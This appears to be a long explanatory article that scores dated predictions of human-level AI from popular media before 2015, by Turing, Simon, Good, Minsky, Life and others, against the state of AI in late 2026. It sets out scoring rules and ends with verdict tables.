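# Dated predictions of human-level AI in popular media before 2015, and how they turned out

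## What counts as a dated prediction and how to score it

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. From the late 1940s to 2014, newspapers, magazines and popular books published predictions that such a machine would exist by a given date. Most of those dates have passed. A few fall in this decade, and well-informed people disagree about whether such a machine already exists. Scoring these predictions requires knowing what each one meant and what machines can do now.

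### Terms

Writers differ on whether "everything a human mind can do" includes physical work, such as cooking in a strange kitchen. Since the 2000s many have used "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean roughly the same thing as human-level AI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, traces the phrase to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, which almost nobody noticed, and to a book project for which the researcher Shane Legg suggested it again around 2001. Older press predictions therefore use whatever words the speaker chose, and "think", "reason" and "match the brain" do not mean the same thing.

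Superintelligence goes beyond human-level AI to mean a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s.

A dated prediction gives a year, a range of years or a number of years for the arrival of a machine with a stated ability. Its horizon is the number of years between the prediction and the date it names. Its due year is the last year in which it could still come true as worded.

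Popular media means newspapers, wire services, magazines (general, business or popular science) and books published for the general public. A forecast from a journal article or conference talk counts only if the press or a popular book repeated it.

The ability a prediction names matters as much as its year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to use.

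### Scoring rules

A prediction's due year comes from its wording, and ambiguities are resolved in the forecaster's favor. "Within thirty years", printed in 1970, falls due at the end of 2000. A range falls due at its later end, so "between 1990 and 2010" runs to the end of 2010. "Around 2000" means 2000, and the size of any miss is noted. "A generation" means thirty years. "Soon" and "in our lifetime" have no due year. "Not before 2100" is wrong if human-level AI arrives earlier.

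Five verdicts cover the cases:

- Met on time: a machine with the stated ability existed by the end of the due year.
- Met late: the due year passed without one, but one exists as of December 2026.
- Failed: the due year passed and there is still no such machine.
- Not yet due: the due year lies ahead and no such machine exists.
- Too vague to score: the wording yields no due year, or no ability that anyone could check.

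The last verdict is common for long-range forecasts in general. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to check the accuracy of forecasts from the 1960s to the 1980s, many of which proved impossible to grade. One, from 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. Some loose forecasts can still be graded, because every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Where the readings give different answers, it is fairest to record each verdict with its reading.

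Confidence needs a separate scale, based on the speaker's own words rather than the headline. The weakest terms are "could" and "might", which commit the speaker to almost nothing. "May well" is a little stronger, followed by "probably" and "I expect", then a plain "will". The strongest are "certainly", "inevitably" and an offer to bet. The scale only ranks these expressions. Turning them into percentages would invent data because, as Open Philanthropy notes, people use "possibly" and "likely" for hugely varying degrees of confidence.

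A few forecasters do state a probability *p*, and their predictions can be graded with the Brier score, (*p* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who in 1990 gave a 90 percent chance of human-level AI by 2010 scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who said 10 percent scores 0.01. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The error is squared so that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

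A forecaster can still score well by answering easy questions, a problem Open Philanthropy also raises. Someone who gave human-level AI a zero chance of arriving by any date up to 2014 would have a perfect record, even if they knew nothing about computers.

Suppose a magazine had printed this sentence in 1995: "Scientists say that within thirty years computers will probably think as well as people do." The horizon is thirty years, the due year is 2025 and the confidence is "probably". "Scientists say" is a consensus claim, meaning a claim that experts generally agree, and it needs evidence separate from the date. The wording allows two readings of "think as well as people". If it means holding a conversation that passes as human, the verdict is "met on time", because machines did that in 2025. If it means doing any desk job a person can do, the verdict is "failed", because no machine could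 in 2025 and none can now. People who have graded the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts have disagreed over this kind of wording.

### Four yardsticks in December 2026

**Conversation.** In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge typed to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person in 73 percent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36 percent when it was told little more than to seem human. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, in 23 percent, so they could spot a weak machine. In fifteen-minute games, judges still picked the newer GPT-5 59 percent of the time.

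Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, dropped the time limit, ran the test in Finnish and predicted in advance that the model would fail. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final judgments, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human 23 times and were right only twice. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that judges do slightly better than chance, but the results don't suggest that judges win when they have time to think.

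*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), a careful study that also set no time limit, points the other way. In its 37 games, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. But the machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model, so the result is evidence against that model and not against later ones. Jones and Bergen's judges also recognized the related GPT-4o as a machine when it had no character to play. By this standard, machines passed the test in 2025, provided they are given a character to play. Passing may not show intelligence, though. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of Jones and Bergen's games, and the two researchers suggest that the test may measure humanlikeness instead.

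**Hard intellectual problems.** On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The day after its release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and several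 independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

Human help varied a good deal. Citing *Quanta Magazine*, Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the October results came from a single prompt, while the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance. People also still choose the problems and have to make sense of the answers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Even so, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on this as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental work there is.

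AI arguably met this yardstick in 2026, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check. Some dated predictions also turned out to be too late, which is the less usual error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

Machines have not met the standard of being able to do any paid mental work. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Its weak point is reliability. Huxiu reports that the model can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 percent success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate. The same article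 describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in four months, fell behind on the rent and approved leave without question. A human manager might fail in the same ways, but an owner would not consider that adequate work.

**Physical work.** Machines have not met this one either. They can do some single jobs, such as driving. The AGI Society cites the driverless-car company Waymo, which publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Doing whatever a person's body can do is much harder. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019, reserved its gold medal for a machine that could pass the "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body, and nobody ever won it. Temtsin and colleagues, in the August 2026 version of their paper, knew of no current technology that could pass.

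### The dispute over whether it has arrived

The most developed case for "yes" appeared in *Nature* early in 2026, written by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence means breadth across many domains and real strength within them. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no single person has either. It also does not require a body that moves. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people did not consider him less intelligent for it.

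The four then sorted the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary discovery, which few humans ever manage. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody asks more than this of a person. Mathematical results from that autumn arguably reach the third.

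Executives made the same claim with less argument. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society objected that neither gave a definition, test or threshold, and said that no generally accepted test exists.

Skeptics gave several reasons of uneven quality. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, made a checkable claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that there would be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, denied that Astra is AGI because the term has no stable definition. But without a definition, denying that Astra is AGI is as poorly supported as claiming that it is. Huxiu's essay treats the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, which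 would rule out AGI for as long as people disagreed.

Marcus makes a better argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that high benchmark scores, even across many tasks, are not enough evidence of general intelligence, because the same systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. This reasoning fits the reliability figures for Astra, but Marcus's numbers come from older studies, from 2023 and 2025, and would need redoing.

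*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, slide from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, likewise finds that the meaning of AGI has shifted since the days when only technical papers used it. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means. Chen and colleagues compare the machine with one person, who is good at some things and hopeless at others, while Walsh compares it with everything people in general can do. Chen and colleagues have a strong case on the first comparison. The old press predictions rarely make clear which comparison was meant.

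### When the yardstick changes the verdict

A 1965 newspaper prediction of a machine as clever as a person by 1985 would fail on all four yardsticks. In 1985 no machine could pass for human in open conversation, solve famous open problems unaided, do any office job or do general physical work, and the same was true in 2014. The closest to an exception is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The organisers of a 2014 event reported that it had passed the Turing test, but Temtsin and colleagues point out that the organisers had mistaken one of Turing's forecasts for a pass mark. For due years this early, the choice of yardstick affects only whether a prediction is marked "failed" or "met late", and a prediction met forty years late still counts as a miss.

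From 2023, the answer depends on which measure is used. GPT-4 came out that year, and in a simpler test with one conversation at a time, judges later took it for human in 54 percent of cases. The table applies the rules to one vague prediction, a machine "as clever as a person", with three different due years.

| Yardstick | Met since | Due 1985 | Due 2025 | Due 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation that passes as human | 2025 | met late | met on time | met on time |
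| Hard intellectual problems | 2026 | met late | met late | met on time |
| Any paid mental work | not yet | failed | failed | not yet due |
| Physical work | not yet | failed | failed | not yet due |

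## Newspapers, magazines and the first AI researchers, 1949 to 1974

The first popular book about computers, Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, came out in 1949. Berkeley expected computers to match the human brain quickly and eventually surpass it, but his prediction has no year attached. It is also unclear what was left to predict, because computers could already think by his definition. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a historian's column on the origins of AI in Communications of the ACM, he counted a machine as thinking if it could handle information, move it between its own parts and flexibly control the order of its operations. A machine that readers could build at home from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers met this definition.

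Researchers soon set harder targets, and several of them gave years.

### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a conversational game now called the Turing test. He predicted that in "about fifty years' time" computers would play well enough to leave an ordinary judge with at most a "70 per cent chance" of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. The prediction fell due in 2000.

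Turing guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits would be enough to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years could produce it (1,000 × 365 × 50 × 60 is about 1.1 billion). This covers only the time needed to write the program down and assumes that the sixty would know what to write, which nobody did. Turing wanted a faster method anyway, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, which is closer to how today's systems were developed.

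In 2000 no program came close. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Heritage essay from around that time, a former Loebner Prize judge reports always being able to spot the machine after a couple of questions. When the judge asked one program twice for its view on declawing cats, it replied that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

Turing's prediction requires a machine to fool the judge only three times in ten, which is well short of human-level AI. If Eugene Goostman's 2014 result is sound, a chatbot met this threshold fourteen years late. Jones and Bergen's experiment, which used Turing's own five-minute setup, is firmer evidence that machines could reach it by 2025, since GPT-4.5 succeeded even without being told to play a character. The verdict is "met late".

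### The perceptron in the New York Times

On July 7, 1958, the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington, where the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a design for a machine that would learn by adjusting the connections between artificial nerve cells. In his simulation on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, the computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* ran a wire-service story the next day. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) quotes its best-known passage, in which the Navy promised a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

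The story gave no date for that list, but it did give one for a smaller prediction, which most retellings leave out. Visionary Marketing (2024) recounts that the Navy expected to have a first machine, able to read and write, in about a year and for $100,000. The machine that Rosenblatt eventually built, the Mark I Perceptron, had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. It told squares from circles with 99.8 percent accuracy and could tell an X from an E after 20 examples. That was impressive for its day, but it was not reading or writing. The dated prediction was due in 1959, and machines fulfilled it decades late. The undated list is too vague to score, even without the question of how to check for consciousness.

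Rosenblatt deserves a good share of the blame for this story, though reporters usually get it. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine", meaning one that could recognize its surroundings without any human training. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also quotes him as saying that "it would be possible to build brains" that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and knew that they existed. The newspaper reported this possibility as something the Navy expected.

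I. J. Good, the mathematician who coined "ultraintelligent machine", commented dryly on the perceptron's publicity in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The company printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). His list of Rosenblatt's main contributions began with the choice of a good name, which had won a "lot of publicity" along with a $100,000 grant. Good understood that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems. Five months after the headlines, he knew of no proper report of the experiments, and had heard only "a rumour" that the perceptron could tell squares from circles.

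### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a logic textbook. In 1957 Simon gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America, and the society's journal printed it in 1958 under both names. In it, they predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".

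Counting from the printed version, these predictions were due by 1968, and none had come true by then. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction had come true by 2026 at the latest, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Levent Alpöge found, though a generous reader could accept an earlier result. Whether the music prediction has come true depends on which critics one asks.

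Simon also made a much broader claim in the talk, that there were "now in the world machines that think" and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is close to a definition of human-level AI, but "a visible future" is not a date. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, finds it unclear what Simon meant, though the ten-year predictions in the same talk suggest that he had a few decades at most in mind.

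Colleagues objected at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had spoken up because they were responsible scientists and wanted intellectual leaders to think about developments "that we judge to be only a decade off" (Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). If that decade covered the broad statement as well as the three narrow ones, human-level AI was also due in 1968. The exchange doesn't make this clear, so the broad statement stays "too vague to score".

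In a 1960 essay on management, Simon made his most famous prediction, that in twenty years, by 1980, machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". He reprinted the essay in 1965, and later writers have counted the twenty years from the reprint, which is probably why American Heritage has him promising this "by 1985".

Quotations usually omit the next lines, in which Simon wrote that, economically, people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work on rough terrain, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on dealing with people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

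Simon could have believed that machines would be able to do everything and still have expected people to keep some jobs, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does a clerk's work a hundred times as fast as a person and a digger driver's work twice as fast. The machine is better at both jobs, but employers gain more by using it for clerical work, so the person drives the digger.

The modest change Simon expected in people's work is better evidence for a weaker reading. He wrote that people would be "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of an organization and "somewhat more involved" in maintaining the system that did it. That forecast is hard to square with machines that could replace anyone. Simon probably meant a weaker claim than the one he wrote. As worded, his prediction was wrong in 1980 and would still be wrong today.

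The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a more cautious estimate in his widely read 1960 paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. An Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and it was right. Licklider allowed five years to develop a close working partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

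### Good's four dates

Good was the most careful of the early forecasters. He usually gave a range or a probability, and he wrote about the subject often enough to show how his view changed.

In the IBM lecture he guessed that developing "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. Counting from the printed version, that gives a range of 1972 to 1989. He was assuming it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Later quotations tend to omit this condition.

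Good gave reasons on both sides. In favor, electronic parts might be a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years, and more reliable. Engineers could select on purpose, whereas evolution had worked blindly. They might also be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. Against this, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and a chimpanzee's has almost as many, so a big brain does not guarantee human intelligence.

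In 1962 he argued that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

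Good drafted his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in 1963 and published it in 1965. In the paper, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also made his case to a wider public in *New Scientist* in 1965 (Toon, 2016, *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*). No one built such a machine by the end of the century, so his forecast, which implies a probability above one half, has a worse Brier score than a fifty-fifty guess.

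By 1970 the predicted date had moved later, to "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) gives the timing as "within a few decades".

| Year of forecast | Central date | Years ahead | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979 | 20 | 1989 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 | 1978 |
| 1965 | none given | none given | 2000 |
| 1970 | 1994 | 24 | 2004 |

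Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later. His target also changed slightly, from a useful brain to an ultraintelligent one, but this matters less than it seems. In 1959 he had thought that a mechanical brain probably would not be really useful until it was close to the point of improving itself.

Good's hardware forecasts were also too early. He was sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, the fastest machine of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. He was roughly right about the design of AI. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Today's leading systems are vast artificial neural networks, trained partly by reinforcement.

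### Minsky and Fortune

Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This prediction has no due year under the rules used here, and the word "may" makes it a weak claim. Even if his lifetime is taken as the deadline, no machine had surpassed humans in general intelligence when he died in 2016.

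In October 1964, *Fortune* published "Will the computer outwit man?" by its staff writer Gilbert Burck. Burck himself predicted that "in twenty years or so" the computer would "doubtless" be turning out disposable popular tunes more cheaply than professional songwriters could. In *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024), *Fortune*'s AI editor judged him wrong by at least a factor of three, which would put the event around 2024. The prediction was due in 1984, so the verdict is "met late", for an ability much narrower than human-level AI.

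Burck also reported that researchers thought "an era dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines" was near. Minsky had used nearly the same words in 1961, but he wrote that the machines would strongly influence the era and "quite possibly" dominate it, a qualification the magazine left out.

By 1967 Minsky had dropped the caution himself. In a textbook on the theory of computation, he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation machines would master all but a "few compartments of intellect" and researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of artificial intelligence. A generation counts as thirty years, so the deadline was 1997, when a machine could beat Kasparov at chess but could not follow a children's story. Whether the prediction has been met since then is harder to judge. The verdict is "met late" if machines only have to do good work in a compartment to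 master it, because few compartments remain where they don't. If they have to work as dependably as a competent person, the verdict is "failed".

John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, may have been even bolder. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Moravec published this recollection 25 years later, so it is weak evidence of what McCarthy expected at the time.

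### The Life article of November 1970

The person credited with the period's most quoted date for human-level AI denied giving it. The date appeared in Brad Darrach's *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, a feature on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that *Life* magazine published on November 20, 1970.

Darrach described a demonstration in which a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled out of the room and down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopped at each open door to look in, and found the platform in the fourth room. Its wheels were too small to climb the platform, so it fetched a ramp, pushed it into place, drove up and nudged the block off. Darrach also wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine about as intelligent as an ordinary person would exist within three to eight years. The machine would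 be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation.

Darrach wrote that he had checked this timetable with other researchers. Many thought it wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but "all agreed" that the machine would come. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 1972 poll in which 42 percent of the computer scientists who answered put the machine more than fifty years off. Darrach also mentioned skeptics, mostly hardware engineers, who considered talk of independent computers "cybernetic hoopla".

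Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky denied it vehemently and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, another historian of AI, mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made up the quotation.

Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, told McCorduck that Darrach had spent a lot of time with the team and won them over with his apparent sincerity. Raphael said the team was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's stay and "never demonstrated anything for him". If so, the trip down the corridor and the episode with the ramp never happened. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

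Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He wrote that with the right equipment the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and deciding to lay bridges over crevices. But Crevier says Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

Muehlhauser sets out the evidence on whether Minsky made the prediction, without claiming certainty. Minsky's denial is good evidence because he made it in 1970, eight years before the prediction could fail. He was therefore not trying to excuse a missed date, although he may well have been embarrassed in front of his colleagues. Three to eight years is also far shorter than the generation he had given in print three years before. And Darrach reported that Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand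 nursery rhymes. According to Papert, it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. Minsky would have been rash to expect, while working on that problem, a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978.

Other evidence points the other way. In the 1997 interview, Minsky also said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that human-level AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981, and in 1967 he had been "convinced" that it would take a generation. He remembered himself as more cautious than he had been. His rebuttal might show exactly what he objected to, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had kept a copy.

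It is fairest to count the date as *Life*'s prediction. Millions of people could read that human-level AI was due by 1978, and the prediction failed, since even today no machine can grease a car, hold its own in office politics and have a fight. The 1967 sentence is much safer evidence of what Minsky believed. The unnamed researchers' estimate of fifteen years, which would mean 1985, depends entirely on the same reporter. So do the article's other quotations, including Minsky's remark about what computers would do once they were in control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

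American Heritage later printed that line with a date, as "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", and attached it to Minsky's statement of 1967. Darrach had given no number of years for it.

### Why they expected it so soon

Simon and Newell put a chess champion first among their predictions because many early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence. McCorduck and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum reconstructed the argument in a 1983 book. Early researchers reasoned that a few general principles underlie all intelligent behavior, and that because chess requires intelligence, they could isolate those principles there as well as anywhere. Once a program played great chess, the same principles would carry over to medicine, business or anything else. Darrach relied on a version of this argument when he wrote that Mac Hack, an MIT program that could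 beat some gifted amateurs, would "probably master the masters" in four or five years.

The last step is weak because great chess players can be quite ordinary at other things, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed out with hindsight. Good saw part of the difficulty at the time. He wanted programs to play "randomized chess", with the back-row pieces shuffled before each game, because otherwise a machine could beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. He also noticed that much of what looks like imagination in chess is routine to a master. If so, a program could play well without any imagination that it could apply to other tasks.

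Early AI researchers had predicted that the methods used for chess would transfer to other tasks. In 1997 Deep Blue was the best chess player in the world, but it could do nothing else. A historian writing in Communications of the ACM observes that people then decided chess had never needed intelligence. To some extent they were changing the standard, but the predicted transfer had also not happened. Chess programs on a phone now beat grandmasters by methods nothing like human thought.

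**Extrapolation from early programs.** Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas, a few months before the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched the field. He meant the Logic Theorist, a program that treated a proof as a path through a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to ignore unpromising branches. It did surprisingly well on textbook theorems. Simon and Newell then tried to extend the method to problems of every kind with the General Problem Solver, which they gave up as too ambitious in 1967.

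Search trees grow quickly with depth. With about 30 legal moves in a chess position, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. Looking eight moves ahead means considering 30⁸, or about 656 billion. A rule of thumb that keeps only the best five moves each time cuts the eight-move total to 5⁸, or 390,625. With good rules of thumb, search can therefore look like a general solution when the problem is small. It stops working when nobody can say which branches to ignore, and nobody could for everyday matters such as office politics. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first successes would have missed this limit, because the early programs worked on problems too small to reveal it.

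Funding may have encouraged bold predictions. Garvey argues that Simon and Newell's predictions helped persuade ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund AI on a large scale. Moravec later recalled that researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". This explains the grant applications of the 1960s better than it explains Simon's 1957 talk, which he gave before ARPA existed.

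Good's argument differs from the others because it concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

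Bertram Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good accepted that a machine with only human intelligence would not be worth the cost. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. His step from human to superhuman intelligence depends on that factor of two, for which he gave no evidence.

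Whether the process explodes also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first machine takes a time *T* to design its successor, and each later machine does this *k* times as fast as the one before. The total time for all the rounds is *T* + *T*/*k* + *T*/*k*² + …, which adds up to *Tk*/(*k* − 1) when *k* is greater than 1. If *T* is two years and *k* is 2, infinitely many rounds take four years in total. If improvements get harder to find by just enough to cancel each machine's extra ability, *k* is 1, every round takes two years, and progress is steady. Good assumed that *k* is greater than 1 without arguing for it.

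The argument gives no year, so the failure of Good's dates doesn't count against it. It did shorten the expected time between later stages. In 1959 Good expected a "very short transition period" between having no good machine and having many exceedingly good ones, and the forecast in *Life* similarly put only a few months between average and genius intelligence. Good therefore thought that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

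None of the dated predictions in the table came true by its due year.

| Year | Speaker | Outlet | Target | Due year | Confidence | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Berkeley | *Giant Brains* | Match and then outstrip the brain | none | will | Computers and brains both process information | too vague |
| 1950 | Turing | *Mind* | Fool three judges in ten after five minutes | 2000 | will | Size of the program, speed of programmers | met late |
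| 1958 | Simon and Newell | *Operations Research* | World chess champion | 1968 | will | Early programs, chess | met late |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | same | Important new theorem | 1968 | will | Early programs | met late |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | same | Music that critics value | 1968 | will | Early programs | too vague |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | same | All problems the human mind handles | none | will | Early programs | too vague |
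| 1958 | US Navy | *New York Times* | Perceptron that reads and writes | 1959 | expects | Learning in artificial nerve cells | met late |
| 1958 | US Navy | same | Walks, talks, reproduces, is conscious | none | expects | same | too vague |
| 1959 | Good | IBM lecture | Really useful artificial brain | 1989 | "my own guess", with a condition | Fast electronics, copying the brain | met late; failed if it must improve itself |
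| 1960 | Simon | Management essay | Any work a man can do | 1980 | will | Early programs | failed |
| 1961 | Minsky | Quoted by Muehlhauser | Surpass people in general intelligence | none | may | Progress in problem solving | too vague |
| 1962 | Good | Quoted by Muehlhauser | Machine that sets off an explosion | 1978 | "my guess" | From lizard to baby to Newton | failed |
| 1964 | Burck | *Fortune* | Cheap mass-produced tunes | 1984 | doubtless | Early music programs | met late |
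| 1965 | Good | Research monograph | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | more probable than not | Neural circuitry, explosion | failed |
| 1967 | Minsky | Textbook | Few compartments of intellect left | 1997 | "I am convinced" | Early programs | met late or failed, by reading |
| 1970 | Good | Environmental journal | Ultraintelligent machine | 2004 | about | As in 1965 | failed |
| 1970 | *Life*, naming Minsky, who denied it | *Life* | Average human intelligence | 1978 | will | Machine educates itself | failed |
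| 1970 | Unnamed researchers | *Life* | same | 1985 | "give us 15 years" | none given | failed |
| 1970 | Darrach | *Life* | Mac Hack beats chess masters | 1975 | probably | Progress of chess programs | met late, by other programs |

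## Newspapers and magazines, 1975 to 2014

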